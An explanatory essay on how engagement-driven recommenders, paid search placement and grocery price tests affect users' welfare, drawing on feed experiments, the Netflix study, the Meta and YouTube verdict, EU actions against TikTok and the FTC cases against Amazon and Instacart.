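Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, largely accepted the diagnosis. Bier wrote that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that attract attention by making people angry. X then multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If that is right, much of the problem came from a crude proxy that X could improve fairly easily. Bier also said that the feed no longer favours replies. That is hard to reconcile with the weights from August 2026, in which a reply still counted for about ten likes.

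The Epstein study is observational, so it cannot prove that replies caused the mismatch. The mismatch also may not be harmful, since someone who values tolerance may have good reasons to read what intolerant politicians are saying. Epstein also worries about feeds matched so closely to people's values that they never see anything else. To judge whether readers get what they want, I would rely more on the post-by-post answers in the Twitter audit than on a general survey of values.

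### Effects that outlast the session

Neither audit shows that ranking made anyone's life worse. Milli and colleagues recorded how people felt immediately after reading a post, and Epstein and colleagues compared feeds with values at one point in time. Neither method can show whether a reader's anger passes within hours or returns several times a day for years.

Researchers can learn more about lasting effects by keeping people on a platform and changing only their feed. Timothy Graham of QUT, an Australian university, describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the For You feed or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to For You became more engaged and 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour, such as crime, inflation and immigration.

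Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. This is probably because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, mostly conservative ones, whose posts stayed in their feeds after the ranking stopped. If so, a chronological feed is not a clean baseline. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their audit, and add that people may write angrier posts because the ranking promotes them. Both effects would make the two feeds more alike than if Twitter had never ranked by engagement.

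The experiment on X found no significant change in how much people disliked the other party. Milli and colleagues cite a similar result from Facebook and Instagram, where Guess and colleagues tested the ranking algorithms for up to three months. So the worse feelings about opponents that people have right after reading a post may not last. These experiments also can't measure what happens when everybody's feed changes at once and writers adapt. Political attitudes are not a measure of welfare either, since a voter who starts to worry more about crime is not necessarily better or worse off.

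### What recommendation adds on Netflix

The case for ranking is stronger where people face a large catalogue and want help choosing. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much Netflix's recommender increases viewing, using data on two million American users and about 7,000 films and programmes. This is difficult to estimate because Netflix recommends crime dramas to people who like crime dramas, and they might have found much of what they watch without the recommendation.

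The researchers therefore built a model of what, if anything, each person would choose to watch on a given day. It predicts a person's tastes from what they have watched before and adds a boost for titles that Netflix recommends. To estimate the boost, they compared people who looked similar in the recommender's data but saw different recommendations. They checked the model against a randomised experiment that made some categories more or less prominent. Its predictions of what people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with the experiment's results.

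With the model, they could estimate what would happen if Netflix used a simpler recommender. Taking current engagement as 100, the results are:

| Recommender | Engagement |
|---|---|
| Random titles | 84 |
| The most popular titles for everybody | 88 |
| The kind of personalised system Netflix used a decade ago | 96 |
| Current system | 100 |

Most of the gain over random titles was therefore available ten years ago. The current system also leads people to watch a wider range of titles than either the popularity list or the older system, and titles with a sizeable but specific audience benefit most.

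Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people are more likely to watch a title when Netflix recommends it to them. About 51 percent of the difference arises because these people were already more inclined to watch it. Another 42 percent comes from targeting, meaning the recommendation affects them more than it would an average user. Only 7 percent is the effect of showing a title to a randomly chosen user. This is encouraging because it suggests that the recommender helps mostly by finding people whom a title suits.

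But a title can appeal to a viewer's impulses or to their considered tastes, and the model cannot distinguish between the two. The researchers, nearly all of them Netflix employees, say that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, but they decline to make precise claims about the value to users. That caution seems right. Their measure of engagement records whether a person watched a title for more than a set number of minutes that day, so it also provides little evidence of whether the viewer stayed up too late.

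### Why it matters who pays

Netflix subscribers pay a fee for unlimited viewing, so an extra hour brings in no extra fee, whereas a service that sells advertising can earn money from every additional minute. The difference is clear in the two-selves model, in which a feed can hold people longer by being either interesting or hard to put down. Suppose one company earns a cent of advertising per item and another charges a fee worth 3 units of benefit per visit.

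| Feed | Items per visit | Advertising revenue | User's benefit before any fee | Would the user pay 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 6 cents | 4 | Yes |
| Harder to put down | 9 | 9 cents | 1 | No |
| Interesting for longer | 9 | 9 cents | 7 | Yes |

The advertising company's revenue rises by half whether it makes the feed harder to put down or more interesting. The subscription company loses its customer if it makes the feed harder to put down but could charge more if it makes the feed more interesting, so it has a reason to care which kind of engagement it gets.

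This advantage depends on customers noticing what a service is worth to them and cancelling when it falls below the fee. Many people forget to cancel, and a subscriber who pays without watching is very profitable. Subscription companies also use engagement to guide their decisions, because it predicts retention and is quicker to measure. The two kinds of business overlap too, as Netflix has sold a cheaper plan with advertisements since 2022. There is still a reason to expect less harm from subscription services, but comparing Netflix with X can't test whether they do less, because films and political posts differ in many other ways.

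### When people use more than they want

Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked a Los Angeles jury why people would keep using a product if they felt they were not having a good experience. This reasonable question has at least two answers.

People may value a service as a whole but get little from much of the time they spend on it. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who had asked for less than $102 were paid to leave Facebook for four weeks, which freed about an hour a day. They therefore valued Facebook at roughly $3.70 per hour of use at most, about half the federal minimum wage. That average includes the most useful minutes, such as those spent reading a message from a sister or finding out where a party is. The minutes that a more engaging feed adds at the end of the evening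 are probably worth much less.

This calculation leaves out users who asked for more than $102, some of whom may get far more from each hour. It still shows how a service can be worth having even if the last half hour on it isn't, a difference that an engagement metric doesn't capture because it counts all minutes equally.

People may instead stay on a platform because everybody else does, like the students in the experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues who used TikTok or Instagram but wished it did not exist. If so, experiments in which a few people leave may understate the benefit of everybody using a platform less. Somebody who leaves Facebook for a month loses touch with friends who are still there, which partly offsets any improvement in mood.

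Leaving Facebook or Instagram improved people's mood only slightly on average, but a small average effect can include serious harm to some users. If leaving a platform improved the mood of 3 percent of users by 2 standard deviations and did nothing for the rest, the average improvement would be 0.06 standard deviations, as in the 2020 Facebook experiment. The average would be the same if everyone's mood improved by 0.06 standard deviations. The two cases call for different responses, and the people whose cases reach court are those with severe problems.

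### K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube

The Los Angeles trial at which Zuckerberg testified concerned a 20-year-old Californian whom the court identified as K.G.M. or Kaley. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and told the jury that compulsive use had contributed to her depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, were also defendants but settled before the trial.

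In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore attacked the design of the products: infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and filters that beautify people's faces. The first two remove the points where somebody might stop, which is similar to making a feed harder to put down in the two-selves model.

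The lawyers also showed the jury internal Meta documents about attracting young users. According to one memo, children aged 11 were four times more likely to return to Instagram than to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13.

The companies replied that Kaley's difficulties had other causes. Michigan Public reports that they pointed to records of emotional and physical abuse at home and noted that her therapist had never documented social media as a factor. They also argued that there is no scientific proof that social media causes mental health problems. YouTube added that it is a streaming platform, not social media.

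On March 25, 2026, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable in a suit that accused them of failing to warn of the risks. *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (Mealey's, 2026) reports an award of $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Meta is also responsible for 70 percent of the compensation, which brings its share of the total to $4.2 million.

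Both companies asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl for a new trial or a judgment overturning the verdict. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Kuhl refused in early June. Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube followed on July 13. The defence objected throughout the trial that evidence about design went into content that Section 230 protects, so the appeals may well be decided on that question instead of on whether the products harmed Kaley.

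The verdict is some evidence about whether Instagram and YouTube harmed Kaley. Jurors heard from therapists, engineers and executives for more than a month, and saw internal documents that outside researchers rarely get. But nobody can observe how Kaley would have done without the platforms. The jury also only had to decide whether they were a "substantial factor", not the only cause or even the main one, so the verdict is compatible with abuse at home having done a great deal of harm.

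The verdict establishes very little about other users. Lawyers do not pick plaintiffs at random, and we cannot infer how common such harm is from even an accurate judgment about one person. The verdict also does not isolate the effect of ranking, because the jury considered ranking alongside notifications, filters and the rest of the design.

The verdict can still change what companies do. The trial was a bellwether, a test case meant to guide how similar suits are handled, and about 2,000 others were pending. The same award in every one of them would total about $12 billion. Many would probably fail or settle for less, but even a modest chance of losing gives a company a financial reason to care about harm that its engagement metrics don't measure.

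### The European Union's case against TikTok

European regulators can act without proving that an app injured a particular person. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. On February 6, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Act through its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

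Those signs could help separate the kinds of engagement that watch time lumps together. An hour of videos on a Saturday afternoon and an hour at two in the morning on a school night add the same amount to total watch time, but the second is much more likely to be unwanted or harmful. TikTok could tell them apart without surveying anybody.

The European Commission also found TikTok's existing protections weak, because users can easily dismiss its screen-time reminders and parental controls require time and skill from parents. The Commission suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks, including at night, and changing the recommendation system. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that a TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

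In July the Commission issued separate preliminary findings about the privacy of minors' accounts. *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book* (McNeil, 2026) also reports the Commission's estimate that 7 percent of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok. Long use does not prove harm, but a group this small could be badly affected without much change in the average for all users.

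On November 6, the European Commission turned to ranking itself. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* raises concern about a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more somebody interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. According to the full press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), if a person repeatedly watches videos about weight loss or body image, the system treats that as a positive sign of interest, even when the content may be triggering.

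The audits found the same weakness in replies on X. A teenager may watch a video about extreme dieting because it is frightening, or because they are already ill, and the recommender records a successful prediction. It is harder to establish how often this happens and how much it worsens people's health. Milli and colleagues note that studies have found YouTube users often reached extreme political channels through subscriptions and links from elsewhere. Researchers had earlier suspected the site's recommendations of leading many people there. Teenagers may likewise seek out dieting videos themselves, though the feed might still make matters worse for them by supplying an endless stream.

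Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the Commission's case rests on TikTok's duties to assess such risks diligently and to adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. TikTok could therefore break the law by failing to investigate a danger, regardless of what an investigation would have found. A final decision against TikTok would not by itself show how much harm its feed does.

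As of early November 2026, the findings were still preliminary. TikTok rejects the latest ones as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026), and the company can respond before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for as much as $186 billion in sales in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

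## Do personalised shop rankings and offers help shoppers?

Online shops are a better test of recommendations than social feeds, because shoppers pay for what they choose and can return it if they regret it. Personalised rankings usually seem to help people find products that suit them. The benefit can disappear if sellers respond by raising prices, or if the shop sells the best positions on the page.

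In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov studied an experiment in which a large online retailer randomly showed some shoppers a personalised order of products and others a standard order with the bestsellers first. The personalised order led shoppers to search and buy more. Neither result proves that shoppers were better off, since people also search more when they can't find what they want. The researchers therefore used the search and purchase data to estimate consumer surplus.

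Estimates like this rely on a model of how people search. Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, built one for the furniture retailer Wayfair. A shopper sees each product's picture, price and rating, but has to click to learn the rest. Shoppers keep clicking while another click seems worth the effort. The researchers therefore use the point at which shoppers stop to estimate how much effort searching takes them, and use their clicks and purchases to estimate their tastes. They express both in dollars, based on how shoppers react to price differences. Random assignment separates the effect of a product's position on the page from the effect of its quality.

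The researchers can then simulate the same shopper under two rankings. Suppose the shopper values the effort of looking at each lamp at 50 cents. With the bestsellers first, they look at 10 lamps and pay $45 for one worth $60 to them. Their surplus after subtracting the search effort is 60 − 45 − 5 = $10. The personalised page looks more promising, so they look at 14 lamps and pay $45 for one worth $70 to them. Their surplus rises to 70 − 45 − 7 = $18, because the lamp is worth $10 more to them and the extra searching takes $2 worth of effort.

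Donnelly and colleagues found that the personalised order raised consumer surplus substantially compared with the bestseller order, even though the algorithm gave some weight to the retailer's profit. They suggest that a retailer may serve shoppers well in order to keep them. Uğurel and Yabe point out that the gains were uneven. In theory, personalisation adds most where tastes differ widely (*Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, 2025), so people with popular tastes should gain least because a bestseller list already serves them well.

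In the Wayfair study, the company randomly turned off personalisation for some of 9 million shoppers over two years from January 2020 and showed them bestsellers first instead. Shoppers with personalised rankings were 10 percent less likely to return what they bought and 2.3 percent more likely to buy again in the same category. Fewer returns suggest less regret, which a search model doesn't capture. In such a model, an impulse purchase counts as a gain even if the buyer regrets it the next day. One of the study's two authors works for Wayfair, but returning a sofa is enough trouble that returns probably reflect real dissatisfaction.

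Korganbekova and Zuber also simulated what would happen if the Safari browser cleared people's browsing history after seven days of inactivity. Recommendations became less accurate, and estimated consumer welfare fell from $25 to $18. The losses were largest for price-sensitive shoppers who find searching laborious.

Shops may keep most of the benefit of personalised recommendations. *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2020) used a field experiment to estimate that recommendations created a surplus equal to 3.8 percent of sales. Two-thirds went to the retailer as extra revenue and one-third to shoppers as lower prices, so shoppers' gain was equal to about 1.3 percent of sales. This estimate may leave out some of the value of finding a better product.

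### When sellers change their prices

A/B tests of personalised rankings can't detect whether personalisation leads sellers to charge everybody more, because both groups of shoppers normally face the same prices.

Suppose a beach hotel appears in the search results of 100 travellers. Half of them love beaches and would pay $130 for a room, and the other half would pay $100. If the hotel has plenty of rooms and no extra cost per guest, it earns $10,000 by charging $100 and only $6,500 by charging $130. So it charges $100, and each beach lover pays $30 less than they were willing to. Now suppose a better recommender shows the hotel to 100 beach lovers and sends everybody else to hotels they prefer. The hotel can now earn $13,000 by charging $130, so it raises its price, and its guests pay the most they were willing to, even though they are all well matched to the hotel.

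Kaye (2025), in *The Personalization Paradox*, modelled how travellers search and how hotels set prices on the travel site Expedia, then simulated increasingly personalised recommenders. With prices fixed, personalisation raised consumer surplus by 2.3 percent of booking revenue, or roughly $0.9 billion a year at Expedia's size in 2013. When hotels could adjust their prices, consumer surplus fell by 5 percent of booking revenue, or about $2 billion. Hotel profits rose by 4.9 percent, but travellers lost nearly twice as much as hotels gained.

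The size of the simulated loss depends on whether Kaye has correctly modelled how hotels respond. The loss would probably be smaller where shoppers have many close substitutes, because they can easily switch if they see a higher price. Still, even a large and well-run experiment on rankings may get the direction of the welfare effect wrong if it holds prices fixed.

Personalised discounts can also leave customers worse off. *Coarse Personalization* (2022) compares giving all customers the same promotion with dividing them into groups and giving each group a different one. Consumer surplus was highest with the single promotion. With three promotions, the firm gained $22,768 and customers lost $13,032. The firm did best with five promotions, but customers then lost more than the firm gained.

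A likely reason is that a blanket discount also goes to people who would have bought anyway, and targeting lets a firm stop giving them the discount. The customers in this comparison may still have been better off than with no promotion. Shops can also use personal data to charge different shoppers different prices, which raises further questions about fairness.

### What a ranking is for

A shop can know a great deal about its customers' tastes and still use the knowledge mainly to raise its revenue. Human and Jones (2024), in *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice*, isolated the effect of that decision in a randomised trial for the British government. They asked 8,009 people what they wanted from a pair of headphones and how much they would pay, then sent them to a simulated shop with 432 products. Participants saw the products in one of four kinds of order:

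| Ranking | Chose the product that best fitted their stated preferences | Average spending compared with the price of that product |
|---|---|---|
| Value and fit to preferences | 19% | £3.41 more |
| Revenue, with some weight on preferences | 6.6% | £7.96 more |
| Random | 2.6% | £15.60 less |
| Revenue, based on household income alone | 1.5% | £17.17 more |

The second ranking may be closest to what a commercial shop would use. People who saw it found a suitable product more often than people who saw a random order, but they spent £4.55 more than people who saw the ranking designed for them. A shop could therefore truthfully report that its recommendations help customers, even though a different ranking of the same products would help them more and cost them less.

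The trial is somewhat biased towards the consumer-focused ranking, because it defines the best product by the score that this ranking used. Four in five people shown that ranking still chose a product other than the best one, so the score probably missed things they cared about. The purchases were also imaginary, and people may be more careful with their own money. People in the group that overspent most and least often found their best match tended to be older, to live in rural areas, to shop online less often and to have little confidence in their digital skills.

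### When sellers pay for position

Many shops also sell places in their search results. A shop might, for example, rank kettles by the revenue it expects from each, counting both its margin on sales and the $2 it charges for each click on an advert. The table shows what would happen if 100 shoppers searched for "quiet kettle" and looked only at the first result.

| First result | Margin on sales | Advert income | Shop's total | Shoppers' surplus |
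|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet kettle | 8 × $5 = $40 | $0 | $40 | 8 × $12 = $96 |
| Ordinary kettle | 5 × $6 = $30 | $0 | $30 | 5 × $8 = $40 |
| Noisy kettle, sponsored | 2 × $5 = $10 | 16 × $2 = $32 | $42 | 2 × $3 = $6 |

The shop puts the noisy kettle first. This earns it an extra $2 and costs its customers $90.

The maker of the quiet kettle can also buy an advert. Suppose the noisy kettle's maker earns $20 per sale before advertising. It could spend up to $40 advertising to these shoppers, which would bring the shop's total to $50. To beat that, the quiet kettle's maker would need to spend just over $10, or about $1.25 for each of its 8 sales. So an auction can return the best match to the top, because the seller of a suitable product makes more sales from the same position. Shoppers may still pay for the advert through a higher price. The auction also works badly when poor products have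 very high margins or when the maker of the best product can't afford to advertise.

A product's position in the rankings matters because many shoppers don't look far down the list. *Artificial intelligence recommendations* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2024) describes research that recorded what Amazon customers saw and bought, and found that they seldom looked past the first couple of results. Labelling products as "sponsored" can reduce the effect of position. In the headphone trial, 30 percent of people chose a product in one of three prominent positions when those products had the label, compared with 38 percent when they had no label. But the labels did not significantly affect how well people's choices suited them or how much they spent.

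### The allegations about Amazon's search results

In an antitrust case brought with a group of states in 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accuses Amazon of knowingly making the kind of trade in the kettle example. According to the complaint, as Fortune (2023) reports, Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told executives to "accept more defects", the company's internal term for adverts that were irrelevant to a search. The FTC says that Amazon accepted these adverts because they brought in more revenue than it lost by making shopping worse.

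The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon boosted junk ads, deleted messages to thwart antitrust probe, FTC says* reports a further allegation that Amazon doubled the number of junk adverts. In passages of the complaint quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *FTC lawsuit makes new claims against Amazon*, the FTC also alleges that Amazon's executives acknowledged "harm to consumers" and said that useful unpaid results could hardly compete with "barely relevant sponsored content".

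If the FTC is right, Amazon measured the damage its adverts did to customers and decided that the adverts were worth it. However, the FTC chose its quotations to support its case, and a remark by one executive may not describe company policy. The allegations also don't include an estimate of how much worse shoppers' purchases were as a result.

Amazon asked for the case to be dismissed, but Judge John Chun let it proceed in 2024 without deciding whether the allegations were true. He threw out a few of the states' claims, according to Fortune (2024). In December 2025 he set the trial for March 29, 2027 (*US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*, MLex). Amazon and the FTC later disagreed about whether to keep that date, because a related trial in California may start late (*Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*, Law360). Rhodes (2026) reported in *Price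 Fixing* on November 30 that both sides had filed their final pretrial answers and that the March date still stood. The judge will decide the case without a jury.

In a separate 2026 lawsuit, the FTC and 22 states allege that Amazon secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion (*FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*, Law360). WNYC's *The U.S. sues Amazon again* puts the number of affected brands and sellers at 1.2 million, which would make the average overcharge about $17,000. Sellers would be the direct victims, but shoppers would pay part of the overcharge if sellers raised their prices to cover it.

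Amazon calls the allegation of a company-wide effort to deceive "patently false". It says it prioritises an advert's relevance over the highest bid, and that this makes shoppers 58 percent more likely to see adverts for products they would consider. The comparison seems to be with selling each place to the highest bidder, which is a low standard. A shopper might care more about whether the advert is as useful as the unpaid result it displaced.

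Amazon also says that advertisers never pay more than they bid, but they could still be overcharged. In the type of auction at issue, the winner normally pays about as much as the next-highest bidder offered. If the top two bids are $2 and $1.20, the winner would normally pay about $1.20, so a price of $1.80 would be about 60 cents too high even though it is below the winner's bid.

### Signing people up for Prime

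Subscription numbers are a simpler example of a metric that can rise without customers benefiting. In a 2023 lawsuit, the FTC alleged that Amazon enrolled people in its Prime subscription service without proper consent and then made it too hard to cancel. The ABA Journal reports that the case went before a jury in Washington state in September 2025 for a trial due to last about four weeks.

Amazon settled in the first week for $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It admitted no wrongdoing and said that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (Fortune, 2025). Amazon also had to give customers a clear way to decline Prime and an easy way to cancel it. A company may settle to avoid the risk and publicity of a trial, so the payment doesn't prove everything the FTC alleged, but its size suggests that Amazon didn't consider the claim baseless.

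An A/B test can count mistaken sign-ups as an improvement. Suppose a confusing button raises sign-ups from 5 to 6 per hundred visitors, and the sixth person never meant to join. The test would show a 20 percent improvement. The company might also use retention as a guardrail metric, assuming that people who joined by mistake will soon leave. But if cancelling is difficult, retention will look healthy too, which hides the mistaken sign-ups. The company would learn more by counting members who pay for months without using any benefits, or by asking new members whether they know they have joined.

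### Healthier and less healthy groceries

Groceries add a difficulty because shoppers can like products that are bad for them. An online supermarket saves customers time by showing them what they usually buy, but someone who buys biscuits every week will still see them near the top of the page when they plan to stop.

Supermarkets also sell positions in their search results. According to INFORMS (2023), an association for operations research, the American grocer Kroger found that its sponsored products varied in relevance to customers' searches. Its analysts built a model to predict which advert each customer was likely to click on and placed the adverts accordingly. This should mean fewer useless adverts, but a click counts the same whether or not the advertised food is healthy.

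Listing products in a different order can lead people to choose healthier food. In a randomised trial published in 2019, Koutoukidis, Jebb and colleagues asked about 1,100 British adults to fill a basket from a ten-item shopping list in an experimental online supermarket. For some of them, the site listed the products in each category from least to most saturated fat. Saturated fat supplied about 21 percent of the energy in these shoppers' baskets, compared with about 26 percent in ordinary baskets. Offering people a swap after they had chosen a product reduced the figure by only about 2 percentage points.

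Changing the order of products probably works, as paid placement does, because many people take one of the first acceptable things they see. It also keeps every product available, so a shopper who wants butter can scroll down to it. However, the participants did not pay for or eat the food, so the trial can't show whether a real supermarket would lose sales, or whether people would make up for a healthier basket by buying snacks elsewhere.

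### Games and countdowns at Temu and Shein

Temu and Shein, online marketplaces with Chinese roots that sell very cheap goods, also try to influence when people buy. Countdowns discourage shoppers from comparing prices or waiting until the next day. Spinning wheels and reward points give them a reason to open the app when they don't need anything.

In November 2024 the European Commission and national consumer authorities told Temu that several of its practices broke EU consumer law. They said it made people spin a wheel of fortune to enter the shop and made false claims about limited stock and purchase deadlines. In May 2025 they raised similar objections to false discounts and deadlines at Shein. A false deadline is easier to condemn than a persuasive recommendation because it misinforms shoppers about what will happen if they wait.

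The Commission has also used the Digital Services Act, the law behind its case against TikTok, to open proceedings against Temu in October 2024 and Shein in February 2026. Both investigations cover potentially addictive design, including rewards for using the app. Opening proceedings means only that the Commission has suspicions to investigate. Its preliminary findings against Temu in July 2025 concerned illegal products, not addictive design.

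Sales figures can't show how much harm these techniques do. If a countdown raises purchases from 10 to 13 per hundred visitors, the three extra buyers may have caught a bargain they would otherwise have missed, or bought something they would have decided against with more time. Returns, which were informative at Wayfair, are less useful here because few people will bother to send back a $4 phone case. To find out, a company could show the countdown to a random half of its visitors and ask the buyers in both groups a week later whether they were glad they had bought the item.

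## What do grocery price tests and personal prices do to shoppers?

Two people who open the same grocery app at the same moment may see different prices for the same eggs. The shop may be running a price test, which assigns prices to shoppers at random, or using surveillance pricing. Dynamic pricing can't explain the difference, because it changes the price for everybody at once.

Companies and legislators use these terms loosely. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, advertised its price-testing software as "dynamic pricing", although shoppers in its tests saw different prices at the same time. DLA Piper's *Maryland's dynamic pricing crackdown* (2026) explains that Maryland's legislators used the same term for a price personalised to one consumer. The distinction matters because a ban on using personal data does not stop a shop from testing prices at random.

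### How a price test works

Suppose a supermarket buys a box of cereal for $3 and normally sells it for $4. To find out whether it could charge more, it randomly splits 4,000 online shoppers into four groups of 1,000 and shows each group a different price during the same week.

| Price | Boxes sold | Sales revenue | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 100 | $400 | $100 |
| $4.40 | 94 | $414 | $132 |
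| $4.80 | 84 | $403 | $151 |
| $5.20 | 66 | $343 | $145 |

Because the groups are random, the differences in sales between them come from the price, apart from some noise. A 10 percent rise from $4.00 to $4.40 reduces sales by 6 percent. Economists call the percentage change in sales divided by the percentage change in price, here −0.6, the price elasticity of demand. Buyers are more sensitive at higher prices. A rise from $4.80 to $5.20 is only 8 percent, but it reduces sales by 21 percent.

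If the supermarket wants the highest margin, its software will pick $4.80, and the supermarket will charge everybody that price from the following week. For every 1,000 shoppers, the supermarket earns $51 more than it did at $4. The shoppers lose about $74 of consumer surplus, mostly because 84 of them pay 80 cents more. If the metric were sales revenue, the software would pick $4.40 and shoppers would lose about $39.

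Price testing can also lead to a price cut. Suppose a yoghurt costs the supermarket $2, and 100 people buy it at $4. If a cut to $3.60 raises sales to 130, the supermarket's total margin rises from $200 to $208 and shoppers gain about $46. Price testing tends to raise prices where people don't react much and lower them where people readily switch.

Real tests change many prices at once. If the software sets milk and cereal prices independently, the shoppers shown each cereal price include the same mix of people seeing cheap and expensive milk, so the effect of milk prices cancels out when the retailer compares cereal prices. This lets the retailer learn about hundreds of products while each shopper sees small changes on only a few.

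A short price test can mislead the retailer. A shopper may not notice paying 80 cents more for cereal this week, but after six months might decide the store is expensive and shop elsewhere.

### What the Instacart study found

In 2022 Instacart bought Eversight, whose software runs price tests for retailers and brands. Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, investigated the tests with Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, and More Perfect Union, a non-profit news outlet. They published the results in December 2025 as *Same Cart, Different Price*.

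In September 2025 the researchers ran five tests covering three Safeway and two Target stores. Most volunteers joined a video call, and one group met in a conference room in Washington, D.C. Everybody in a test selected the same store on Instacart, added the same 18 to 20 items to their basket and sent in screenshots of the prices. Of 437 volunteers, 193 sent usable submissions.

Instacart showed more than one price for 74 percent of the items. On those items, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. At one Washington Safeway, a dozen eggs had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Total basket prices differed by about 7 percent on average.

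These figures compare the highest price with the lowest, which makes the differences sound larger than those most shoppers would experience. At the Seattle Safeway, a box of Wheat Thins crackers cost $3.99 for 8 percent of participants, $4.31 for 8 percent, $4.69 for 22 percent and $4.89 for 62 percent. The top price was 23 percent above the lowest but only about 3 percent above the average of $4.73.

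Whether the test raised or lowered prices also depends on what the crackers would have cost without it, which screenshots taken during the test can't show. Instacart told the researchers that most customers see the standard price. If that was true here, the standard price was $4.89 and everybody else got a discount. If the standard price was $3.99, the test raised the price for 92 percent of participants.

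The study provides no evidence of surveillance pricing. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and previous use of Instacart, and found only small differences that chance could explain. People in the conference room saw the same kind of price variation as people spread across the country. Participants fell into groups that saw identical prices for every item, and somebody whose basket was cheap overall could still see the highest price for peanut butter. These results fit Instacart's statement that it assigned customers to prices at random, without using personal or demographic data. But the sample was too small and unrepresentative to rule out a modest link with income or race.

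### Where the $1,200 comes from

Groundwork Collaborative estimated that price differences like these could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. It multiplied Instacart's estimate of what such a household spends on groceries, $363 per person per month or $17,424 a year in total, by the 7 percent gap between baskets.

This is the difference over a year between a household that always gets the highest prices and one that always gets the lowest, if both buy all their groceries through Instacart. With random assignment, hardly anybody would always get the highest or lowest prices unless Instacart kept people in the same price group for a long time.

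Suppose a household does 52 weekly shops of about $335, and each total is equally likely to be anywhere from the lowest price to 7 percent above it. On average, such households would pay about $610 a year more than if they had always received the lowest price. About two-thirds would finish the year within $50 of that average, because lucky and unlucky weeks tend to even out. The $610 is a loss from testing only if the store would otherwise have charged the lowest price.

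The larger effect on shoppers probably comes after a test, when the retailer uses the results to set prices for everybody. Instacart claimed that Eversight could raise a store's sales by 1 to 3 percent and its "incremental margins", which Groundwork Collaborative explains as the extra profit from each additional sale, by 2 to 5 percent. If all the additional sales revenue came from charging more for the same groceries, a household spending $17,424 a year would pay $174 to $523 more, whichever test group it had been in. If the revenue came from price cuts that led people to buy more, the household would be better off. The claim is advertising, and Instacart doesn't specify in it how much of the revenue came from each.

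Groundwork Collaborative also objects that people can't compare shops properly when prices vary between customers. Someone comparing Instacart with another store sees only their own group's price that day. This could matter more than the price differences between customers, because shops have less reason to keep prices low if customers can't tell which shop is cheaper.

### How Instacart and the government responded

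Instacart ended retailers' price tests on December 22, 2025, less than two weeks after the study came out. Retailers and food brands can still test promotions and discounts through the platform, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*.

That exception matters because shoppers pay the price after the discount. A store that wants to charge half its customers $5 and the other half $4 can list the item at $5 and show a $1 discount to a random half. Discounts can also be targeted. Instacart told the researchers that brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide on discounts and promotional offers.

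The researchers also found that the advertised discount could vary while the price stayed the same. Every shopper at one Washington Safeway saw Heinz ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. A test like this would measure how much a bigger apparent saving increases sales. If the original price is invented, the extra buyers bought the ketchup because of false information, as with the false countdowns that European regulators objected to at Shein.

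Reuters reported on December 17, 2025 that the FTC was investigating Instacart's pricing technology. The agency would not confirm the investigation, but told Consumer Reports that it was "disturbed" by what it had read. In March 2026 the Republican-led House Oversight Committee also began asking Instacart about its use of AI and consumer data in pricing (*Letter to Instacart*, 2026).

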